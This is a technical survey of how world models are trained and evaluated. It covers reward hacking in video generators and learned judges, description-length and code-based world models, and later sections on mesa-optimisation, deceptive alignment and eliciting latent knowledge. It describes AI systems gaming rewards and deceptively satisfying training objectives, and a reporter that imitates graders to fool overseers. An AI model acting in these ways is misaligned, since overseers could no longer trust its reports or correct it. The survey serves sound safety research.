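| L3 | Does it look physically possible? | Questions about physics, object permanence |
| L4 | Do different actions have the right effects? | Path error after a change of action |
| L5 | Are the predicted rewards and successes right? | Precision and recall |
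| L6 | Do policies rank as they do in reality? | Correlation of success rates |
| L7 | Does using the model improve decisions? | Task success |

L4 is the first level that separates a model of actions from a generator of likely videos. Yu and colleagues don't treat the ladder as a single scale, since a latent model can plan well without producing images. L7 isn't sufficient by itself either, because task success also depends on the planner, the reward model and the data.

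They surveyed about forty papers that offer world models for decisions or robot data. The most common evidence was L1, L7 or both, and only about a dozen papers reported L6. They found essentially no papers that measured the *exploitability gap*, the difference between the value a model predicts for a plan optimised against it and the value the plan actually earns. In the earlier example of 1,000 worthless plans, this gap was 3.2.

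Results can differ between levels. Yu and colleagues cite WorldArena, a benchmark on which models ranked differently by visual quality than by usefulness. In RoboWM-Bench, video quality didn't reliably predict whether a robot could carry out the actions shown.

### When the test becomes the reward

A score that is useful for comparing models may stop being useful when training optimises it. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) reports that existing rewards favour sharp, stable clips and so encourage generators to suppress motion. These rewards often don't penalise errors such as sliding feet or objects passing through each other.

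Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, measured a clear case. They trained a generator on simulated videos of objects that fall, fly through the air or slide on ramps, all with constant acceleration. They then fine-tuned it with a reward for obeying this law. If $\phi_t$ is the shift of each pixel between frames $t$ and $t+1$, constant acceleration implies

$$\phi_{t+1}-2\phi_t+\phi_{t-1}=0,$$

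and the reward penalised any departure from zero. A falling object satisfies the equation, but so does an object that never moves or isn't there. With this reward alone, objects in the generated videos began to vanish. Yet the error in acceleration, measured against the true simulation, fell by 23.8 per cent, the largest improvement of any method they tested.

The error measure probably contributed to this result. It calculates acceleration from differences between successive positions, and at 16 frames per second this multiplies any jitter in position by 256. A frozen object doesn't jitter, so it can have a smaller acceleration error than an object that falls correctly but with some jitter.

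Le and colleagues stopped objects from vanishing by adding a second reward, which compared visual features of the generated video with those of the true simulation. The improvement in acceleration error shrank to 8.5 per cent, while the improvement in position error rose from 3.9 to 12.4 per cent. Someone choosing between the two generators by acceleration error would have picked the one whose objects vanished. With both rewards, every measure improved, including on falls and throws outside the training range.

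Learned judges can fail more broadly. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained robot video models with two standard judges. The rewards barely changed and the videos hardly improved. Some videos scored high because blur or shadow hid their errors, the background was simplified, or there was little motion. In a separate test, both judges gave a positive reward to all 60 clips, of which 57 showed failed tasks and 3 didn't show enough to tell. Another program had labelled the clips, so some labels may be wrong. Rewarding failure does limited harm if success earns more, since training compares rewards within a group of attempts. But if every attempt in a group fails, training reinforces the failure with the highest reward.

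Li and colleagues built a stricter judge that describes a video before receiving the task, then checks the description against a fixed list of requirements. A final rule gives zero reward when failure is established or evidence is missing. They built one version on the model Doubao 2.1 Pro and another on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Adding the final rule cut positive rewards for the 60 clips from 48 to 0 with Doubao and from 51 to 3 with Qwen, but they had developed the judge on the same clips. Training with the Doubao version improved three robot video models by 0.8 to 3.1 points, as measured by Qwen's answers to questions about the task.

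Other teams reward motion separately. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) scores motion and physical plausibility apart from overall preference, because a single overall score penalises static videos too weakly. *PhyMotion* (2026) rewards realistic three-dimensional body movement, but still found isolated cases where the generator suppressed or simplified difficult actions.

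A model trained against a learned judge doesn't always learn to game it. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) used three vision-language models as judges, which voted on the answers to 4 to 12 questions about each scenario. Human checks found no clear evidence of gaming.

### Is a comparison with the truth harder to game?

One reply is to reward agreement with the true outcome, as RLVR-World does. An exact copy of what happened then gets the best possible score, whereas a learned judge might score a polished but wrong prediction above a blurry but correct one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) gives some support from another field. It trained language models to write programs that solve the equations of physical systems. Rewarding accuracy against hidden reference solutions gave better solutions than rewarding programs only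 for running validly, even on kinds of equation absent from training.

Rewarding a model for matching the true outcome guarantees much less about its accuracy when the reward compares only part of that outcome. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, a reward for matching the true depth map reduced position error by 1.7 per cent but increased the errors in velocity and acceleration by 3.0 and 4.2 per cent. Wu and colleagues trained versions of their video model on five different error measures, and each version generally did best on the measure it was trained on.

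*RoboAlign-R1* (2026) calls reconstruction and perceptual errors weak proxies for physical plausibility and for whether a long task ends correctly, and instead trains a reward model to imitate a multimodal judge. That judge might detect a missed grasp that covers few pixels, but it again risks rewarding a failure that looks convincing. Wu and colleagues had earlier tried using a vision-language model to judge whether simulated robots succeeded, but found it unreliable and used people instead. Based on those people's judgements, robot control programs succeeded in the RLVR model at rates closer to their real ones than in the original model or in handmade simulators.

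True outcomes also exist only for actions that someone has tried, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether their training helps with others. Gu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCycle*, found a way around this for camera movements. Moving forward and turning, then reversing both movements, must return the camera to its starting view in any static scene. A cycle of $m$ actions and their reversals gives frames $o_0$ to $o_{2m}$, and frame $i$ should match frame $2m-i$. The reward is

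$$\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{i=0}^{m}\exp\big[-\alpha\, d(o_i,o_{2m-i})\big],$$

where $d$ is the average distance between matching points in the two frames and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the reward falls as that distance grows.

A model would earn the full reward if its camera never moved, or if the camera covered only 90 centimetres for every metre commanded in both directions, because the two errors cancel. Gu and colleagues therefore also rewarded correct responses to individual actions, and they tested the trained model with a different point-matching program from the one used to calculate the reward. Over 125 frames, the distance from the starting view fell from 0.076 to 0.026 and action accuracy rose from 63.5 to 83.3 per cent. An earlier method that rewarded only individual clips had already reached 82.9 per cent, so the cycles contributed little to the gain in action accuracy. They may have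 helped more with combined movements such as turning while moving forward, where accuracy rose from 13.6 to 55.3 per cent.

Over 381 frames, the model's distance from its starting view nearly halved, from 0.302 to 0.163, but its action accuracy rose only from 7.3 to 9.5 per cent. The accuracy measure may be unreliable at that length, since the original model scored 69.5 per cent over 253 frames.

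## Can a model be learned by scoring explicit hypotheses about the world?

Most of the losses and rewards described so far score predictions, and the model is whatever a network comes to contain as its score improves. An alternative is to write candidate models down, as formulas or programs, and score the candidates. For a candidate $M$ and data $D$, Bayes' rule says that

$$P(M\mid D)\ \propto\ P(M)\,P(D\mid M).$$

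The *prior* $P(M)$ is the probability of the candidate $M$ before observing the data $D$, the *likelihood* $P(D\mid M)$ is the probability that $M$ gives to $D$, and the *posterior* $P(M\mid D)$ is the probability of $M$ after observing $D$.

Log loss measures the likelihood, so this method still scores models by their predictions, but it adds a prior. If two candidates give the recorded data the same probability, the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays at its prior value however much similar data arrives. This is true of the four rules for the lamp, which all fit the operator's log perfectly.

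### Rules and exceptions in bits

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of two lengths:

$$-\log_2 P(M)\;-\;\log_2 P(D\mid M).$$

The first is the number of bits needed to write down the model, in a code that gives probable models short descriptions. The second is the number of bits needed to write down the data using the model. The principle of *minimum description length* is to choose the model with the smallest total.

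Suppose a panel has six switches and a lamp. Someone tries each of the 64 settings once and records whether the lamp is lit. On average, one record in 20 is wrong. The rule "lit when switch 3 is on" matches 61 of the records. It is one of 12 possible rules (six switches, each "on" or "off"), so specifying it takes 3.6 bits. A table with an entry for every setting matches all 64 records but takes 64 bits. A third candidate keeps the rule and lists the three exceptions, which takes another 6 bits per exception. Given a candidate, encoding a record takes 0.07 bits if the record matches it and 4.3 bits if it doesn't.

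| Candidate | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total | Total if a second round gives the same records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 3.6 | 17.5 | 21.1 | 38.5 |
| Rule with three exceptions | 21.6 | 4.7 | 26.3 | 31.1 |
| Table | 64.0 | 4.7 | 68.7 | 73.5 |

After one round, the rule scores 47.7 bits better than the table, which makes it about 200 trillion times as probable, even though the table fits the data better. If a second round produces the same three exceptions, they are probably real, and the rule with exceptions becomes the most probable.

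These lengths depend on the language for describing models, and the data can't determine which language to use. A preference for short rules also can't identify the original lamp's rule, because "the switch is on" and "it is dark outside" are equally short. It only counts against the longer rules, "both" and "either". A prior that includes some knowledge of what switches are for would favor the correct rule.

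### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression is a simple case of this approach, in which the candidates are formulas and the score combines fit and length. For the six planets known to Kepler, the formula $T=a^{1.5}$ gives the period $T$ in years to within about 0.1 per cent, where $a$ is the distance from the sun in units of the Earth's distance. A fifth-degree polynomial can fit all six points exactly, but it needs six precise coefficients. For Uranus, discovered in 1781, the short formula gives a period of 84.1 years and the polynomial gives about −600 years, while the true period is 84.0 years.

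This search is easy because someone has already chosen distance and period as the variables. When no good formula exists, the formula it finds means little, as with the five "laws" of gravity from the orbit network. Even a formula that fits well may not be the only one that does. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025) used neural networks as stand-ins for scientists and found that one network can learn many different explanations of the same physical phenomenon.

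### Programs as world models

Programs can express rules that are awkward to write as a single equation, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Language models have made it practical to search for such programs. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an agent that writes a Python program to explain its past interactions with a simple grid world. The program must also be optimistic, meaning that a planner using it can find a way to earn reward, which gives the agent something to try. The agent needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and could adapt to a new environment by editing its code. The finished program also runs without further calls to the language model (survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

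Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, used this approach at Google DeepMind to play ten board and card games, four of which they had invented. For each game, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules in English and records of five games, and wrote a simulator. The procedure then went as follows:

1. Turn every recorded move into tests of the simulator's next state, legal moves, observations and rewards.
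2. Run the tests, and send the error message from a failed test back to the language model with a request for a repair.
3. Keep several versions of the program, and repair most often those that pass many tests or have had few repairs.
4. Stop when a version passes every test or the budget runs out.

A standard search algorithm chose each move by running 1,000 simulations in the finished program. In nine of the ten games, this player matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. In the five games without hidden information, it did about as well as the same search using the game's true code. The clear failure was gin rummy, a card game whose scoring has many stages. Its simulator still failed about a fifth of the tests after 500 calls to the language model.

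In a deterministic game, a program has a likelihood of 1 if it reproduces every recorded move and 0 otherwise. Testing a program against the records therefore gives its likelihood, and the prior is implicit in which programs the language model tends to write first. Five games are not much data for ruling out wrong programs. In a harder version of the experiment, the records left out the players' hidden information, and the language model also had to write code that reconstructs a possible history from what one player saw. For a bargaining game, this code passed every test on the recorded games but only 67 per cent of similar tests on new ones.

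A correct program's predictions don't drift over a long simulation, because it applies the same exact rule at every step. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) generates simulators from declared rules, without training data, and reports that the accepted programs stay exact over long rollouts.

Games whose rules aren't given are a better test of learning. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had coding agents play 25 unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. The agent keeps a Python model of the game, checks that it exactly reproduces everything seen so far, and regularly receives a prompt to replace special cases with shared rules. The prompt is an informal version of a description-length criterion, since the model's length isn't measured in bits. The agent solved 8 games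 completely with GPT-5.4 and 15 with GPT-5.5.

In a follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) removed these parts one at a time. The complete system always ranked first, sometimes narrowly, and prompts to simplify helped in three of four settings. But with GPT-5.5, an agent that kept its model as ordinary text did better than one that had to maintain a program but lacked the checks. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the text version completed every level and used 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. The text agents could still write and run code, and the games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol came out. Even so, a strong language model doesn't seem to need a permanent program to play these games well.

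### Many small programs

A single program has to get everything right at once, which is hard in a world with randomness or many moving parts. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of short programs instead, each covering one regularity, and combined their predictions for the next observation $o$:

$$p(o)\ \propto\ \prod_i p_i(o)^{\theta_i}.$$

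A program that doesn't apply to the current situation gives every outcome the same probability, so it has no effect on the product. Training chooses the weights $\theta_i$ by maximum likelihood, then discards the programs with low weights. The score is again a prediction loss, but an engineer can read each part of the resulting model.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on two Atari games, starting from less than a minute of recorded play. In Montezuma's Revenge, where reward requires a long sequence of correct moves, their planner scored 100 in both the original game and a rearranged version. WorldCoder scored zero in both, as did an agent trained for 20 million steps without a model. In Pong, their planner lost by an average of 12 points and WorldCoder by 17, while the agent without a model won by 17. The method learned the laws of motion but not the state representation, which depended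 on software that finds the objects in each frame and that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust by hand for each game.

### A rule that the tests never trigger

Suppose a rule matters in one of every 1,000 samples. The chance that 1,000 independent samples all miss it is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

Reducing this to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 samples. In the meantime, a program without the rule can pass every test, and a plan's success may depend on the missing rule.

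Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, tested this with a cart on a track. A small reward lies on the left and a larger one on the right, behind a wall. Language models wrote a simulator from 40 recordings of random driving and equations of motion that omitted the wall. A simulator passed if it matched every recorded step to within a billionth of a unit. About 1.1 per cent of random recordings include a collision with the wall, so roughly 63 per cent of sets of 40 should contain none.

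Of 40 independent sets, 20 contained no collision, and for all 20 the simulator passed even though it had no wall. A planner that used it drove right, hit the wall and stayed there, replanning the same route at every step. In a larger set of runs with a handwritten simulator that lacked the wall, the planner earned an average reward of 0.02, compared with 17.77 for a planner with the true model. A stricter tolerance wouldn't have helped, because the simulator was exactly correct everywhere except at the wall.

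Aguilar Martín proves that in such a case, no score that compares models only on the recorded inputs can favour the true one. Any preference for it has to come from the prior or from the description of the task. A preference for short programs favours the wrong program here, since the one without a wall is shorter. The language models' own priors sometimes had the opposite effect. In a similar experiment with a pendulum that has a stop on one side, some accepted programs also included a nonexistent stop on the other side, which the data couldn't rule out.

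When the recordings did include a collision with the wall or the stop, GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. They failed in all 156 attempts when the obstacle was a region in a plane. In one version of that experiment, the search failed even though the evidence was sufficient, since a three-line least-squares fit recovered the region from every sample.

Programs are especially prone to this kind of hidden error, because a program missing one line can be correct on every input except those that need that line. If a model's predictions can change only gradually with its inputs, a large error at one point implies errors at nearby points, so tests are more likely to find them.

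Better tests can help more than a stricter pass mark. A companion paper, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), studied a board game with a tiebreak rule that decides 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of games between competent players. A simulator without the rule predicted every move in its tests correctly, but a player who planned with it won 40.4 per cent of games, compared with 49.5 per cent when planning with the true rules. In a second game, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks from random play and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner produced four failed checks, enough to reject the program.

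That planner had the true rules, which a learner wouldn't, but a learner can still test its plans. If someone had run the cart planner's first plan in the real environment, the cart would have hit the wall. A person could also have found the fault by reading the code, if they knew about the wall. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) counts readability among the main advantages of code over neural networks, and readability matters most for rules that the data don't cover.

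### A network trained towards the posterior

Even a program that passes good tests is only one of the hypotheses that fit. A Bayesian learner keeps all of them and averages their predictions:

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_M P(M\mid D)\,P(y\mid x,M).$$

The thermostat's log, for example, fits a working heating unit and a broken one equally well. Suppose these are the only two theories and are equally probable beforehand. If the unit is off and the room is 10 degrees too warm, averaging their predictions puts half the probability around 9 degrees and half around 5. A network trained only to predict the log could put all the probability on either answer.

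Nobody can list every theory of the world and average their predictions, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes training a neural network to approximate that average directly. The system, called Scientist AI, is mainly intended to be a predictor with no goals of its own, but the proposal also provides an objective for learning about the world.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the current version. The network, or Predictor, takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns a probability $Q(y\mid x)$. If $P_n$ is the posterior after $n$ items of data, the training objective $J$ must satisfy

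$$J(Q)\ge 0,\qquad J(Q)=0\ \text{ only if }\ Q(y\mid x)=P_n(y\mid x)\ \text{ for every query}.$$

The hypotheses are causal models in the form of programs, and the prior favours short ones.

Most text records what people say rather than what is true, so Scientist AI would train on data that label each item as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a *communication act*, such as "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards". The truth of the society's claim is then a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to assign it a probability. A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements whose truth is also hidden and that could help answer a query, and the Predictor averages over their possible truth values.

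The only optimum of $J$ is the posterior, which can differ from the truth. For the data to lead towards the true causal model, Bengio and colleagues require that the hypotheses include that model, that the data be informative enough to identify it, and that the laws behind future events already operate in the past data. For example, if the data come from a thermostat that always runs the same routine, an ideal Scientist AI would remain uncertain about the heating unit.

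The proposal is still a specification. The July 2026 paper describes what sorting data into facts and communication acts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. The Predictor would not start from an existing language model, though its designers say that fine-tuning one with their objective could provide useful evidence. By contrast, current "AI scientist" systems judge hypotheses by heuristics or experimental scores and don't maintain probabilities for the competing ones, according to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026).

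One objection is that exact Bayesian inference is intractable, so nobody can compute $P_n$ and compare the network with it. Training has to rely on indirect signals, such as whether the network's answers are consistent with the data and with one another. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy guarantees apply in the limit of more data and computation, and that until then the system should leave wide safety margins and decline to answer when it is too uncertain.

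The Predictor might also learn to treat "X is true" as "people usually say X", because its training data would contain few confirmed facts outside science. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the intended meaning instead, because a single fact can explain many reports, measurements and contradictions at once, which makes it the shorter explanation. But a widespread mistake can also explain why many people say the same thing. The researchers present this expectation as an assumption and suggest testing it, for example by checking whether the answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates the question.

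### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another. Suppose it rains on 60 per cent of days, independently, and a learner considers only two hypotheses, a 50 per cent chance and an 80 per cent chance, both of them false. The divergence from the true distribution is 0.029 bits per day for the first and 0.151 for the second, so the first gains an average of 0.122 bits on the second each day. After 100 days the first is typically about 5,000 times as probable as the second, and after 1,000 days the learner is practically certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent.

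In general, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest divergence from the truth, measured on the recorded data. Even the best of these may be badly wrong about actions that nobody tried. Averaging over hypotheses doesn't fix this, because nearly all the weight ends up on one of them. In the rain example, giving two-thirds of the weight to 50 per cent and one-third to 80 per cent would produce the correct forecast of 60 per cent. Bayes' rule doesn't settle on those weights, because it treats each weight as the probability that its hypothesis is the true one.

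Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by allowing programs of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. It is then more plausible that the class includes a true hypothesis, but a real system can examine only a tiny fraction of those programs. If the true one is too long to find, the system is in the same position as the learner with two hypotheses.

A learner can detect some of these failures by checking whether the data are typical of what its most probable hypothesis predicts. If that hypothesis gives a 50 per cent chance of rain each day, it predicts about 500 rainy days in 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16. The actual number would be around 600, so the hypothesis is almost certainly false even though its posterior probability is close to 1. Exact tests make such a failure obvious, as in Gin rummy, where no program passed. Neither kind of check would have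 found the missing wall, because none of those 20 sets of recordings contained a collision.

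## Does training for prediction alone produce only a predictor?

A prediction loss scores a network's outputs, not how the network computes them. Nobody can check a large neural network by reading it, as they could check that a game simulator written in Python contains only the rules of the game. Some researchers therefore worry that training for prediction could produce a system with its own goal, which predicts well during training only because doing so serves that goal.

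The usual terms for this come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). An *optimiser* is a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that lower the loss. If gradient descent finds a network that is itself an optimiser, that network is called a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective is called a *mesa-objective*.

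The mesa-objective has to agree with the loss only on the training data. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it learned to search for red things instead, it would still do perfectly in training. In a maze with blue doors, it would navigate just as well to some other red object. Their example involves reward, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that mesa-optimisation can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including on next-word prediction.

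### From shallow rules to a search

Suppose engineers train a network to predict the second part of a surveillance video from the first. The argument that this could produce a mesa-optimiser starts from the fact that each step of gradient descent changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest from their current values. Early in training, the network has only a crude model of the room, so it improves fastest by learning shallow rules, such as "whatever is moving keeps moving".

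These rules may develop into deeper ones as the model improves, or they may persist and slow the learning of something better. Under log loss, the gradient that raises the network's score for the correct answer is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives to that answer. A shallow rule that raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.95 therefore cuts this gradient to a tenth of its original size on those examples.

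Experiments support this part of the argument well. The Othello networks learned a "bag of heuristics", the orbit networks learned no consistent force law, and some video models copy the last frame. But a heuristic isn't a mesa-optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that for much more capable networks, a search may be simpler to describe than a list of answers. Writing down the route through a maze with 1,000 two-way junctions takes up to 1,000 bits, while a short program can solve any maze. If training strongly favours short descriptions, they argue, it might produce the general program even when the training data contain only one maze.

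They also give a simple model of when a search is worth learning. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a different strategy, and training can do a total amount $P$ of optimisation. Building a search of strength $x$ into the network uses up $f(x)$ of this. Training has to divide the rest among all $N$ situations, but the network can apply its search in full to whichever one it meets. The total optimisation for each situation is

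$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

If building a search of strength $x$ requires $f(x)=10x$, this expression equals $P/N+(1-10/N)\,x$. The search is then worth building when there are more than ten kinds of situation, and a camera in the real world films far more than that. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

Applied to world models, the argument is that a full account of everything a camera might film would be enormous, and that a network could be much smaller if it worked out the part it needed for each video. The conclusion then depends on the objective of this search. If the objective were some lasting state of the world, the network could predict accurately as a means to that end, since training would change it further if it predicted badly. Many different goals would lead to the same accurate predictions, but there is roughly one correct world model,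 so a training process that selected for simplicity might be more likely to find a system with one of those goals. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*, in which the system models the training objective and satisfies it only as a means to something else.

A penalty on a network's description length would favour a system that derives a model over one that stores it, because deriving the model takes less storage. A penalty on computation time would have the opposite effect, because deriving a model and then running it takes longer than just running it. Hubinger and colleagues offer both effects as hypotheses and say it is unclear how far realistic training methods would select for mesa-optimisers.

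### Doubts about the search

A network can't derive everything when it runs, because it receives one input at a time, while training draws on the whole dataset. It can't work out the layout of a particular city from a ten-second clip, for example. If training built much of the world model first, the search could start from there and would be more capable. But this would weaken the argument from simplicity, because a network that already stores most of the model saves less by deriving the rest.

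The argument also gives more reason to expect that a network will search than that it will have a separate goal. A network might search for the most probable explanation of a video with the sole objective of fitting the video. It would count as a mesa-optimiser, but its objective would be close to what the engineers wanted.

Gradient descent might also be unable to produce a complicated search algorithm, because it improves a network in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that a large part of the algorithm might have to be in place before it brings any benefit. But *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient descent can train a transformer to carry out depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as it goes and then backs up to try another. With $k$ layers, the network can look ahead $1+2^{k-3}$ steps, which is 9 for six layers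 and 129 for ten. The training data, however, were worked examples chosen to teach search. The proof doesn't show that ordinary text or video would teach it, or that the network would use it for a goal of its own.

That result also affects the proposal to prevent mesa-optimisers by limiting computation. A transformer's computation is already limited because each input passes through a fixed number of layers, but the formula shows that a few extra layers can allow a much deeper search. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a well-tuned preference for fast networks can largely prevent the deception that a preference for simplicity would encourage. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* gives a reason to doubt this. If a fast network solves its task by searching over other models, the quickest such search need not return the fastest model, so the model it finds could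 be deceptive.

### The safety case for pure predictors

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) takes a fairly favourable view of prediction training, comparing it with training a system to satisfy human preferences. Even with a perfect world model, a system trained on preferences would need a long description of what humans prefer. A deceptive system could avoid storing that description by having a simpler goal and working out during training what its trainers want. Deception would simplify a predictor much less, because nearly all the complexity lies in the world model, which the deceptive system needs too, and the remaining instruction, to output whatever is probable, is very short.

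They add that the loss scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't directly reward a network for planning ahead to influence later predictions. A predictor also gains little, at first, from representing that it is a network in training, which it would have to do to deceive its trainers. For these reasons, they consider prediction the easiest case they know of for getting a network's objective to match its training objective.

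The main complication is what *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls the *camera*, the process that turns the world into data. For a language model, this includes everything from people writing web pages to a company filtering them. A predictor has to represent that process and extend it to new cases, such as text from years after the data were collected, and the training data don't determine how. Storing a rule such as "whatever these websites show" takes some space. A deceptive system could leave the rule out and work out, when needed, which extension best served its goal. But it would need its own camera to measure progress towards that goal, so which system is simpler depends on which camera takes longer to describe. Nobody has measured this for a real network. The paper suggests keeping data collection as simple as possible.

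People make long-term plans, so a network that predicts people well needs some way to compute such plans, and further training could lead it to use that machinery to choose its own outputs. A predictor might also solve a hard problem by searching over programs, and then run a harmful one that it found. Unlike an agent with good aims, it would have no reason to avoid this. Even a perfect predictor with no goals can be dangerous if someone asks it to continue a document that a hostile AI probably wrote, because an accurate continuation is what the hostile AI would write.

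The case also applies to fewer systems than it might seem to, because companies usually train language models further with rewards. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls it plausible but uncertain that the result is still a predictor, one that predicts text of the kind that earns high reward. The alternative is that training keeps the planning part of a simulated helpful person, discards the rest, and leaves an agent. The AI company Anthropic described a similar disagreement in 2026. On one view, a language model is like a simulation engine and the assistant is a character inside it. On the other, the network has aims beyond producing plausible text and plays the assistant for its own reasons. Anthropic uses the idea of simulated characters as a useful working model, but says it is unsure how complete it is.

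### Looking ahead is not the same as having a goal

The nearest experimental evidence comes from studies of whether language models prepare for words they haven't yet produced. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared a base version of Gemma-2-2B, trained to predict text, with a version tuned to follow instructions. They counted a model as planning if a feature in its activity pointed to a later word and suppressing that feature removed the later word, changed the next word, and changed at least one word between the two.

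In one case, the instruction-tuned version was writing code to sort a list of pairs by their second element. A feature for the "1" that selects this element was active before the network wrote the comma leading up to it. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the network closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The base version also planned, but less effectively, so instruction tuning seems to have refined an ability that prediction training had already produced. Neither version planned consistently. When completing a rhyming couplet, the tuned version selected its rhyme only at the last word.

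Larger networks plan ahead more often. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" should follow. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases where it was correct, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the later word made "an" less likely. When writing couplets, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

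A probe can make this ability look more common than it is. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme with a probe on activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. The second line switched to the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The information was present at the line break in those models, but their rhyme came from the word that ended the first line.

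Looking ahead like this is part of predicting well. A network that has already selected "accountant" gives a better probability for "an", which lowers the log loss. A mesa-optimiser would also have to compare alternatives by an objective of its own, and a dangerous one would need an objective other than prediction. None of the three studies found such a comparison or a non-prediction objective in a network trained only to predict, and no other report of one from 2025 or 2026 is known. This is weak evidence against mesa-optimisers, because the experiments tested for particular upcoming words and most of the models also had instruction tuning. The experiments would not have detected a search that extended over a long document, or one that only much larger networks could run.

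### When the camera can't show what happened

A predictor with no goal can still cause its users serious problems. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a planner picks the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The planner could choose such a sequence because the footage would look fine.

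The network would probably have to represent the theft somewhere to predict that footage from the actions. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a *reporter*, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal activity. People would train it on cases simple enough that they could be sure of the answer. But two different reporters do equally well on those cases. The *direct translator* reads the answer from the predictor's representation of the room, while the *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and answers accordingly.

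| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft (in training) | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft (in training) | Empty stand | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a picture (never in training) | Diamond | No | Yes |

This is the gap between state and observation again. The labels come from people who saw only observations, so the labels can't be used to distinguish a reporter that describes the state from one that describes how the observations look. If people make mistakes, the wrong reporter fits the labels better. For example, if they misjudge one training case in a hundred in a predictable way, the human simulator can match every label, while the direct translator matches only 99 per cent. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend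 on having more sensors than a powerful planner can fool.

The predictor also isn't guaranteed to represent the theft, because even a perfect predictor needs to track only what affects later observations. If the theft never showed in the picture, the loss would not require the network to distinguish a theft from a quiet night. Even an honest reporter might then find no knowledge of the theft in the network.

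Christiano and colleagues work through their example with a *Bayes net*, an explicit list of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. If the world model were a Bayes net and people had written the procedure that draws conclusions from it, any search would be in code they could inspect, and it is hard to see where the second optimiser in the mesa-optimiser argument could be. But the Bayes net is only a convenient test case. Christiano and colleagues expect a real network to reason in a messier way, with heuristics and different kinds of model for different situations. Relying on this objection would require a training method that produces such a net without the shallow rules that gradient descent tends to build first. Even with a Bayes net as the predictor, the human simulator would still be a problem in the vault example.

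Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An answer counts as honest if it gives the value that the system's own model makes most probable. If the people or programs that grade the answers make mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will imitate the graders instead of being honest. If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that imitates them. So no method that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct.

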